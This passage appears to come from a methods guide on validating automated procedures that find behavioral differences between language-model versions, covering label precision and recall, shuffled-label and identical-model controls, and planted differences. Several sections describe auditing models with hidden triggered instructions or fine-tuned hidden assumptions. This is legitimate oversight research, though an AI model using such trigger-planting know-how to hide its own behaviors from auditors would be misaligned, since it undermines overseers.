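The members used to test a label should be a random sample of the cluster, because those nearest the center are easier to describe. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tests cluster coherence by mixing four sentences from one cluster with one from another and asking GPT-4.1 to find the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was right about 94 percent of the time when the four sentences came from near the center, but only 72 to 77 percent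 when they were random members. One of its errors came from a cluster that mixed opposite opinions on the same topic. A label written from the central sentences alone could miss such a mixture.

### Choosing the non-members

Suppose the company assigns 10,000 of the new version's test answers to 50 clusters. One cluster has 400 answers, and its label is "apologizes". The nearest cluster has 600 answers, mostly refusals, many of which also begin with an apology. The verifier reads 200 members, 200 answers from the nearest cluster and 1,000 of the remaining 9,000. The company then scales the results up to all 10,000 answers and does the same for a more specific label:

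| Answers | Total | Fit "apologizes" | Fit "apologizes for a mistake the user pointed out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 400 | 90 percent, or 360 | 84 percent, or 336 |
| In the nearest cluster | 600 | 60 percent, or 360 | 6 percent, or 36 |
| All others | 9,000 | 2 percent, or 180 | 0.1 percent, or 9 |
| All answers | 10,000 | 900 | 381 |
| Recall | | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| Precision | | 40 percent | 88 percent |

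If the company had compared 200 members with 200 random non-members, "apologizes" would have fit 180 members and about 11 non-members, for an apparent precision of 94 percent. Few random non-members come from the refusal cluster, where the label is wrong most often. A test with only random non-members would therefore favor the vaguer label, which has the higher recall.

The company still needs some random non-members, because estimating precision requires weighting each group by its true size. Small samples make this estimate quite uncertain. The 0.1 percent for the specific label comes from one answer in a sample of 1,000, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.56 percent, or 50 answers, which would lower the label's precision to about 80 percent.

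Nearby non-members also help in writing the label. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet examples from a cluster and from its nearest neighbors, and has it write a title, a description and rules for what to include and exclude. A judge then assigns each held-out text one of the 64 labels, which is demanding because the choices always include the labels of neighboring clusters. The judge was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for guessing. The labels are clearly informative, but with this many errors it would be risky to estimate a cluster's size from its label alone.

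### The share of all answers

A company that reports "4 percent of answers apologize" has combined the cluster's size with the label's wording. According to the table, 9 percent of answers apologize. The two shares are related by a simple formula:

share of answers that fit the label = cluster's share × recall / precision

For "apologizes", this is 4 × 0.90/0.40, or 9 percent. For the more specific label, it is 4 × 0.84/0.88, or 3.8 percent, so the cluster's share happens to be nearly right. If a label has equal precision and recall, the two shares match even when the label and the cluster cover partly different answers.

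Readers will assume the number is the share of answers that fit the label, so the company should check the label against every answer, or a random sample, and report the share that fits. Unlike a cluster's size, this share doesn't depend on how many clusters the company asked for. With 20 clusters instead of 50, the program might have merged apologies and refusals into one cluster with 10 percent of the answers. If the share is important, the company should also use human labels to correct it for the verifier's errors.

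The same mistake can create a false difference between versions. Suppose 9 percent of both versions' answers apologize, but the old version mostly apologized while refusing, so those answers are in the refusal cluster. The apology cluster might then contain 4 percent of the new version's answers and 2 percent of the old version's, and the company could wrongly conclude that apologies have doubled. Before making any claim in the label's words, the company should test which of each version's answers fit the label, whatever cluster they are in.

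### How far a label's predictive power can fall

A company often cares about a cluster because it predicts something, such as user complaints. The label may not predict complaints as well as the cluster does, because the answers that fit the label are somewhat different from those in the cluster. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) proves a limit on how much predictive power is lost. The paper states the limit for the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which is active on some texts and inactive on others, but it holds for any yes-or-no grouping, including a cluster.

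Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether the user complained. The separation score S of a grouping is the average of Y inside the group minus the average outside it, ignoring the sign. Then

difference between S(label) and S(cluster) ≤ (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares outside the cluster and outside the label)

The cluster and the set of answers that fit the label mostly overlap. Because Y is between 0 and 1, the answers that belong to only one set can change that set's average by at most their share of the set. The division accounts for the change in the average of the answers outside each set, which is small when the sets are small.

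Suppose users complain about 45 percent of the answers in the apology cluster and 10 percent of the others, so S is 0.35. For the specific label, the smaller of precision and recall is 0.84, and the limit is 0.16/0.96, or 0.17, so the label's separation score must be between 0.18 and 0.52. For "apologizes", the limit is 0.60/0.91, or 0.66, which is larger than S, so the label might not separate complaints at all. The limit describes the worst case, so a vague label may still predict complaints well, but the company would have to test that directly. Y can also be whether the new version wrote the answer. If a cluster separates the versions, its label will too, provided the label's precision and recall are high enough.

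HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues built on this result, trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome, and has GPT-4o write three candidate labels for each feature. To write a label, GPT-4o compares texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, which serve as nearby non-members. GPT-4o-mini then checks each candidate on 100 texts of each kind, and the method keeps the one with the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

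Using random texts instead of weakly activating ones made no significant difference to F1, but that comparison also used the most strongly activating texts in place of texts from the top tenth of activations. The resulting labels were narrower, with higher precision and lower recall.

Movva and colleagues used Yelp restaurant reviews to test how much a label's fit affects how well it predicts star ratings. For each of 20 features, they generated ten labels and kept the two with the highest and lowest F1 (medians 0.79 and 0.53). On 10,000 held-out reviews, the best-fitting labels together explained 76 percent of the variation in ratings, and the worst-fitting explained 61 percent. The better-fitting label predicted ratings better for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, a label about billing and refund disputes explained 10 percent of the variation, and a vaguer one about managers responding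 to complaints explained 0.3 percent.

The main experiment used three datasets: Yelp reviews labeled by rating, pairs of news headlines labeled by which got more clicks, and US Congress speeches labeled by the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged every hypothesis on held-out texts, and a regression used all 20 judgments to predict the label. A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the three other methods had 24, 23 and 20. With valid p-values, 60 false hypotheses would produce only 0.15 significant results on average, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the 45.

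Some of the 45 hypotheses overlap. At least three of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses describe rude staff in slightly different words, and with 10,000 reviews, near-duplicates can each reach significance in a joint regression. Some effects are also small. Speeches about economic growth were only 1 point more likely to come from a Republican, so that hypothesis reached significance because the regression also accounted for the other 19. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini's judgments predict the outcomes, but people did not check whether those judgments were correct.

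### A confidence interval for the fit

Carlson's method tests thousands of preset concepts and treats the description of each one as a classifier. A language model reads held-out texts and uses only the description to guess whether the concept is present. The score is the share of texts on which the guess matches the sparse autoencoder's output, which is taken as the right answer. Because the held-out texts were not used to choose the concept or write its description, an ordinary confidence interval for this share is valid.

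Carlson advises against cross-fitting here, because the language model would probably write a different description for each part of the data. In the first inflation experiment, the held-out set had only about 130 texts. With that few texts, a score of 75 percent, Carlson's cutoff for a well-described finding, has a margin of error of about 7 points. A description whose true score is 70 percent would pass about one time in ten. When several descriptions are tested, the best score also tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

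Agreement is a poor measure for rare concepts. In the apology example, "apologizes" agrees with the cluster assignments on 94 percent of answers, but a label that fits no answer would agree on 96 percent. Carlson also defines precision and recall versions of the score with their own confidence intervals, though the published applications use agreement. For a cluster that contains only a few percent of the answers, a company should use precision and recall.

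A description can score low because the classifier applies it poorly, and a better language model might apply it more accurately. Carlson therefore treats the score as a conservative estimate of the description's quality. The same test works for descriptions that people write, including people who hope to find a particular result.

Some statistically significant findings have no good description. In the experiment with news articles, three concepts passed the strictest test, but none of their descriptions reached the 75 percent cutoff. A company with such a result has evidence of a difference it can't yet describe. It can show readers examples of the texts but should leave out the label.

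## Checking the whole procedure against known answers

A company can design every step correctly and still have a fault in how the procedure runs. A bug might put test answers into the proposer's prompt, or a file name might show the verifier which version wrote an answer. The company can't detect such a fault from the list of findings, because nobody knows what the correct list for two real models is. It can find the fault by running the whole procedure, with every instruction and threshold unchanged, on data where it already knows the answer.

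The first check compares two copies of the same model, the second shuffles the version labels, and the third plants a known difference. The first two count false findings. They come before the third because, as Huang and colleagues argue, a greater ability to detect real effects means little until the rate of false claims is under control.

### Two copies of one model

The company collects two sets of answers from the old version and calls one of them "new". Every hypothesis about a difference is then false, so a procedure with a 10 percent false discovery rate should report a difference in at most one run in ten.

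One clean run is weak evidence, because even a procedure with a 50 percent false alarm rate has a clean run half the time. If 20 runs are all clean, the company can be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below 14 percent. If five of the 20 runs produce false alarms, it should look for a bug, since a procedure with a 10 percent rate would produce five or more only about 4 percent of the time. At the roughly 9 cents per hypothesis that Pope and colleagues paid in model fees, 20 runs of 200 hypotheses would cost about $360.

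The two copies must be the same, but a company that rents a model may get a compressed variant from one provider and the original from another. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, and provides a million answers from five models and their altered variants for practice. *AgentProv* (2026) addresses the same kind of question by shuffling the labels of two services within each prompt template 1,000 times. For this check, it is simplest to draw both sets of answers from one service in random order, so that any change in the service affects them equally.

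Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this check by having its diffing agents compare identical models. Each agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts and then writes its own. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model, and after at most ten turns it must report either a difference or "no difference found". The team describes the rate of false reports as low, and expects it to fall further if one agent proposes a difference and another tests it. The check matters more here than it would for a fixed list of hypotheses, because the agent decides when it has enough evidence. Even if 50 runs produced no false reports, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent.

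### Shuffled labels

The second check uses the real answers of both versions. For each prompt, the company tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "old" and "new", as it did to set a threshold. This time it then reruns the whole procedure, starting with a proposer that reads the discovery answers under their shuffled labels.

Because the shuffle comes first, the check covers the proposer, the screening and the merging of duplicates as well as the final test. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies the same principle to classifiers trained on the internal states of language models. Where the researchers had used the data to choose a classifier's settings, they repeated that choice in each of 1,000 shuffles. A company can't afford to run a proposer 1,000 times, but 20 runs will show whether false alarms are much too common.

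Shuffling the labels can expose a fault that comparing two copies of one model cannot. Suppose the company wrongly puts answers to the same prompt on both sides of the split. Two copies answer a question about chest pain in the same way, so no difference between them carries over from the discovery side to the test side. In the shuffled data, the two versions answer it differently, and one coin toss decides the labels for its answers on both sides. A gap that arises by chance among the discovery answers will therefore also appear among the test answers, and a false hypothesis based on it will pass.

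Shuffling removes every difference between the versions at once, so it can't test a claim that one difference is larger than another. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how much this matters in audits of bias. Many audits flag a pair of identities, such as Muslim women, if a model's answers about the pair lie farther from a reference group than its answers about either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add, Muslim women lie 5 points from the reference (the square root of 3² + 4²), and the audit flags them although the combination has no effect of its own. A test against shuffled labels doesn't catch this error, because shuffling also removes the separate effects of each identity, so 5 points looks large by comparison.

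Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets in which each identity had its own effect and combinations had no extra effect. The usual criterion with shuffled labels flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 pairs per dataset, and at least one in every dataset. They also compared each pair with the sum of its separate effects, using a null hypothesis that removes only the extra effect of the combination. This test flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per dataset. When they planted real combined effects, it found 84 percent of them, against 32 percent for the usual criterion with a similarly repaired null. When answers were rounded to a questionnaire's scale, however, the new test raised a false alarm in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent.

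The company would face the same problem with the claim that the new version has become more cautious about medicine in particular. If warnings rose by 8 points on every subject, the rise on medical questions would stand out against shuffled version labels, so the claim would wrongly pass. A better check keeps the version labels and shuffles which prompts count as medical. This keeps the general rise in the data and removes only its link to medicine.

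### Planting a difference

The third check is to plant a difference and see whether the procedure finds it, because a procedure that never reports anything passes the first two. *DiffSpot* (2026) asks models to spot changes between two images of a web page. Two models reported no change in any of 500 identical pairs, but only because they wrote almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a change in 0.4 percent of the identical pairs and found about 31 percent of the real changes. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found more of the real changes, but also reported changes in 9 to 13 percent of the identical pairs.

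In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark called SynD5 to check a system's hypotheses against known answers. A language model wrote 300 pairs of text collections that differed in two ways. For example, one collection might be entirely in English and the other entirely in French, while 60 to 100 percent of the first was about sports and the same share of the second was about art. The system received a goal, such as comparing topics, and scored only if its best hypothesis named the difference in topic. The difference in language was a distractor, meaning a real and more obvious difference that the user had not asked about.

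GPT-4 named the right difference in 27 percent of the problems when it had both the goal and a verifier, 8 percent with only the goal, 15 percent with only the verifier, and 5 percent with neither. The corresponding scores for GPT-3 were 12, 4, 2 and 1 percent. These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to what a current proposer would achieve, but the goal and the verifier each improved the results of both models.

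Google DeepMind's team planted differences between two copies of a chat model by giving one copy a hidden instruction. The team combined three behaviors (replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", using British spelling) with seven triggers. All 50 seed prompts met some of the triggers, such as being written in English. Four met the trigger of mentioning an animal. None met the trigger of containing a spelling error, so an agent had to find that one on its own.

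An instruction can change a model's answers even when it doesn't apply, so the team inserted it only after another model confirmed that the trigger was present. A finding earned half a point for the right behavior and half for the right trigger, with a quarter for a version that was too narrow. One copy answered in French when a prompt had fewer than 30 words. An agent reported that the copy did so for prompts under about 175 characters, and earned full marks.

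The agents often solved the problem wholly or in part, but they were much better at naming the behavior than the trigger. In a second experiment with subtler behaviors, one copy reversed its usual indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indents by four spaces and the other by two, but did not mention the animals. This is false as a general claim, because the two models indent alike on every other request for code. A company that planted only unconditional differences would not discover that its proposer makes this mistake. The team cautions that the gap between naming behaviors and naming triggers may reflect its choice of both.

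A person or a language model must also judge whether a finding matches the planted difference, and that judgment can be wrong. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), a language model and a person gave the same score (no match, partial match or full match) to 80.3 percent of more than 1,000 hypotheses. A company that plants only 20 differences can have people judge every match.

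### A trained model with an incomplete answer key

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, is another way to plant a behavior. The team tested its agents on the version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. No agent found the assumption, but the agents reported that the trained model writes short, single paragraphs with little formatting, leaves out the reminder that it is an AI when safety is at stake, and answers puzzles without showing its work. The team spot-checked several of these findings, and they held up. Kempf and colleagues, whose two methods also missed the assumption, found the same shorter, less detailed answers and found that the model invents more facts.

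If the company scored such a test by the intended behavior alone, it would count several true findings as false and conclude that its procedure was worthless. The team blames the trained model for the result. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's update suggested that the model learned a short, plain style along with the assumption because its training examples were written that way. The reader proposed training the model on answers it had written while instructed that the user was a woman, so that only the assumption would change. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise reports that comparing a trained model with its original fails to isolate the implanted behavior, and proposes methods that amplify that behavior. For a first check of a procedure, the known answers are clearer when the behavior comes from a hidden instruction than when it comes from training.

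### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer like a certain sort of person, such as someone who believes in Hinduism or wants to acquire power. They used 36 personas, chosen because they show up in free text. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and each group of prompts took its statements from one persona's theme.

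For each planted persona, they looked for differences between the two models in the 35 groups of prompts about the other personas. In each group, GPT-5 read 20 pairs of answers and wrote one hypothesis. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, then read 80 unseen answers and rated from 0 to 100 how well each matched the hypothesis's description of the first model. They kept hypotheses whose ratings separated the two models at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, and repeated everything four times.

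Nearly every hypothesis passed, 34.6 of 35 on average. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether each one named the planted persona. In every run at least one did, but on average only about 65 percent of the groups produced one that did. So for a typical persona, about 12 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test without describing what the researchers had planted. (On a sample of 60 hypotheses, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 83 and 77 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 77 percent of the time.)

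The share varied widely:

| Planted persona | Groups of prompts that recovered it |
|---|---|
| wants to influence the world | 88% |
| believes in Confucianism | 87% |
| interested in music | 64% |
| believes in atheism | 48% |
| against immigration | 38% |
| against LGBTQ rights | 10% |

Pope and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figures. The model seems to resist playing some personas, so they barely show in its answers. Others, such as support for gun rights, show only when the prompt touches on the subject. Prompts about the personas that were hardest to recover were among the best at revealing the others. Statements against LGBTQ rights, for example, revealed 87 percent of the other personas, perhaps because people with different convictions answer them differently.

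The persona against LGBTQ rights is the clearest case of hypotheses passing the test without naming the persona. About 30 or more of the 35 must have passed, because the number passing varied so little across personas, but only three or four named this one. Most of the others probably passed because they described something else that had changed. The instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, and a verifier can tell a speaker with opinions from an assistant that says it has none. Giving the first model the same instruction with a neutral persona would remove that difference.

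Passing therefore shows that a hypothesis helps a verifier tell the two models apart, but a wrong or vague description can also do this if it accompanies the real change. Pope and colleagues accept this, saying that a validated hypothesis need not be accurate in every clause. A higher AUC is only a rough guide to which description is right. Hypotheses that named the persona had an average AUC of 0.96, and those that did not had 0.90, which would still look excellent. Testing single predicates helps, since the verifier then has to find the named property in the text, but a predicate that accompanies the real change can still pass.

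### Three real changes

Pope and colleagues then applied the same system to the three altered Llama models from earlier sections, where nobody has a full answer key. The averages over three runs were:

| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC in the same group | AUC in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reasoning | Persona statements | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | Wikipedia openings | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
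| | Trick questions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Ten edited facts | Persona statements | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | Wikipedia openings | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | Trick questions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Forgot Harry Potter | Persona statements | 135 | 0 | | |
| | Wikipedia openings | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | Trick questions | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

(The paper's prose swaps the Wikipedia openings and the trick questions for the first model; these figures follow its results table.)

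For the edited model, the ten facts are part of the answer key. One edit placed a man's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed a death in Tajikistan. One accepted hypothesis held that the edited model turns entertainers into political figures with ties to Albania and the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain except by the edits. Scores on a standard test of how likely a model is to answer "yes" to each persona statement had changed by only about 1.5 points on average.

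As with the Gemma model, the hypotheses accepted for the forgetting model on the Wikipedia openings don't reveal the change the model's makers intended. They describe the blanks and wrong facts, but none mentions Harry Potter.

Pope and colleagues take the 0 of 135 as evidence that their system doesn't invent differences. It is good evidence, since the result held in all three runs. But it doesn't show that the models behave alike on those prompts, because the test can miss small differences. With 400 judgments per hypothesis, the first hypothesis to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60, which for a yes-or-no property is a difference of about 20 percentage points.

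The counts also depend on the verifier. When Pope and colleagues changed the verifier, the average number of accepted hypotheses for the edited model fell from 29.3 with Qwen to 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini. All three verifiers ranked the three model changes in the same order of size, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one count.

### A control that changes only length or format

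A procedure can pass the first two checks and still report false differences, because neither check can detect a verifier that makes more mistakes on one version than on the other. Two copies of one model write the same kind of text, so the verifier's mistakes affect both equally and cancel. Shuffling the labels gives each side the same mixture of old and new answers, so the mistakes cancel there too. The verifier that mistakes ordinary words for slang more often in longer answers would pass both checks, then report a rise in slang between the real versions if the new one writes longer answers.

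The company can expose it by comparing the old version's answers with copies altered only in length or format. For format, a program can remove the headings and bullet points without changing the words. The only true findings are then about formatting, so if the verifier accepts a hypothesis about tone, honesty or caution, the error must be the verifier's.

Length is harder to isolate. In one of its planted tests, Google DeepMind's team had a model rewrite its own answers to be about 10 percent longer with few other changes. The company could do the same with a larger increase, but the added text might contain real slang or real warnings. A cruder method is to add to each answer a neutral passage that people have found free of slang, so that the true share of answers with slang can't change. If the verifier flags 95 of the 500 original answers and 121 of the lengthened ones, as it would with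 the error rates in the earlier example, the added length caused all 26 extra flags.

This control needs almost no human labels, whereas measuring the same fall in specificity directly took about 490 labeled answers from each version. But it covers only the features the company thought to vary. If the new version's vocabulary misleads the verifier, only labels on that version's answers will reveal it.

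### Estimating what the procedure misses

Kempf and colleagues note that their way of scoring hypotheses can't show whether true differences go undetected. Planted differences can, if the company chooses their size. It takes two sets of the old version's answers and, in one of them, has a model add an unrequested warning to 50 of 500 answers that lack one, which plants a rise of 10 points. It repeats this with 20 different behaviors and records where each one drops out:

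| Stage | Behaviors left |
|---|---|
| Planted | 20 |
| Proposer wrote a matching hypothesis | 14 |
| Hypothesis survived screening | 12 |
| Hypothesis passed the final test | 10 |

Here the procedure finds half of the 10-point differences, and most of the losses come from the proposer. Showing it more batches of answers would help more than a larger test set. If the company has confirmed nine differences of about this size between its real versions, it can estimate how many it missed:

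missed ≈ confirmed × (1 − share found) / share found

If the procedure finds half of the planted behaviors, the estimated number missed is nine. But with only twenty planted, the share it finds could be between 27 and 73 percent, so the number missed could be anywhere from 3 to 24. The estimate of nine is probably too low, since people tend to plant behaviors that are easy to describe and notice. Pope and colleagues left out 99 of the 135 available persona categories because not all of them show reliably in free text.

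The company can also estimate how many differences it missed without planting any. Ecologists estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. In the same way, the company can run its procedure twice with different proposers. If one run confirms 12 differences, the other confirms 10, and 6 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The two runs found 16 differences in total, so about four remain. The calculation assumes that the runs miss differences independently, which often won't be true. Google DeepMind's agents and both of Kempf and colleagues' methods missed the assumption that the user is a woman, so comparing their lists would not have revealed it.

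The company can also get known answers from the people who trained the new version, by having them write down, before anyone sees the findings, what they meant to change. If they trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests and no confirmed hypothesis concerns refusals, either the training failed or the procedure missed its effect. A set of prompts that tests for refusals will show which.
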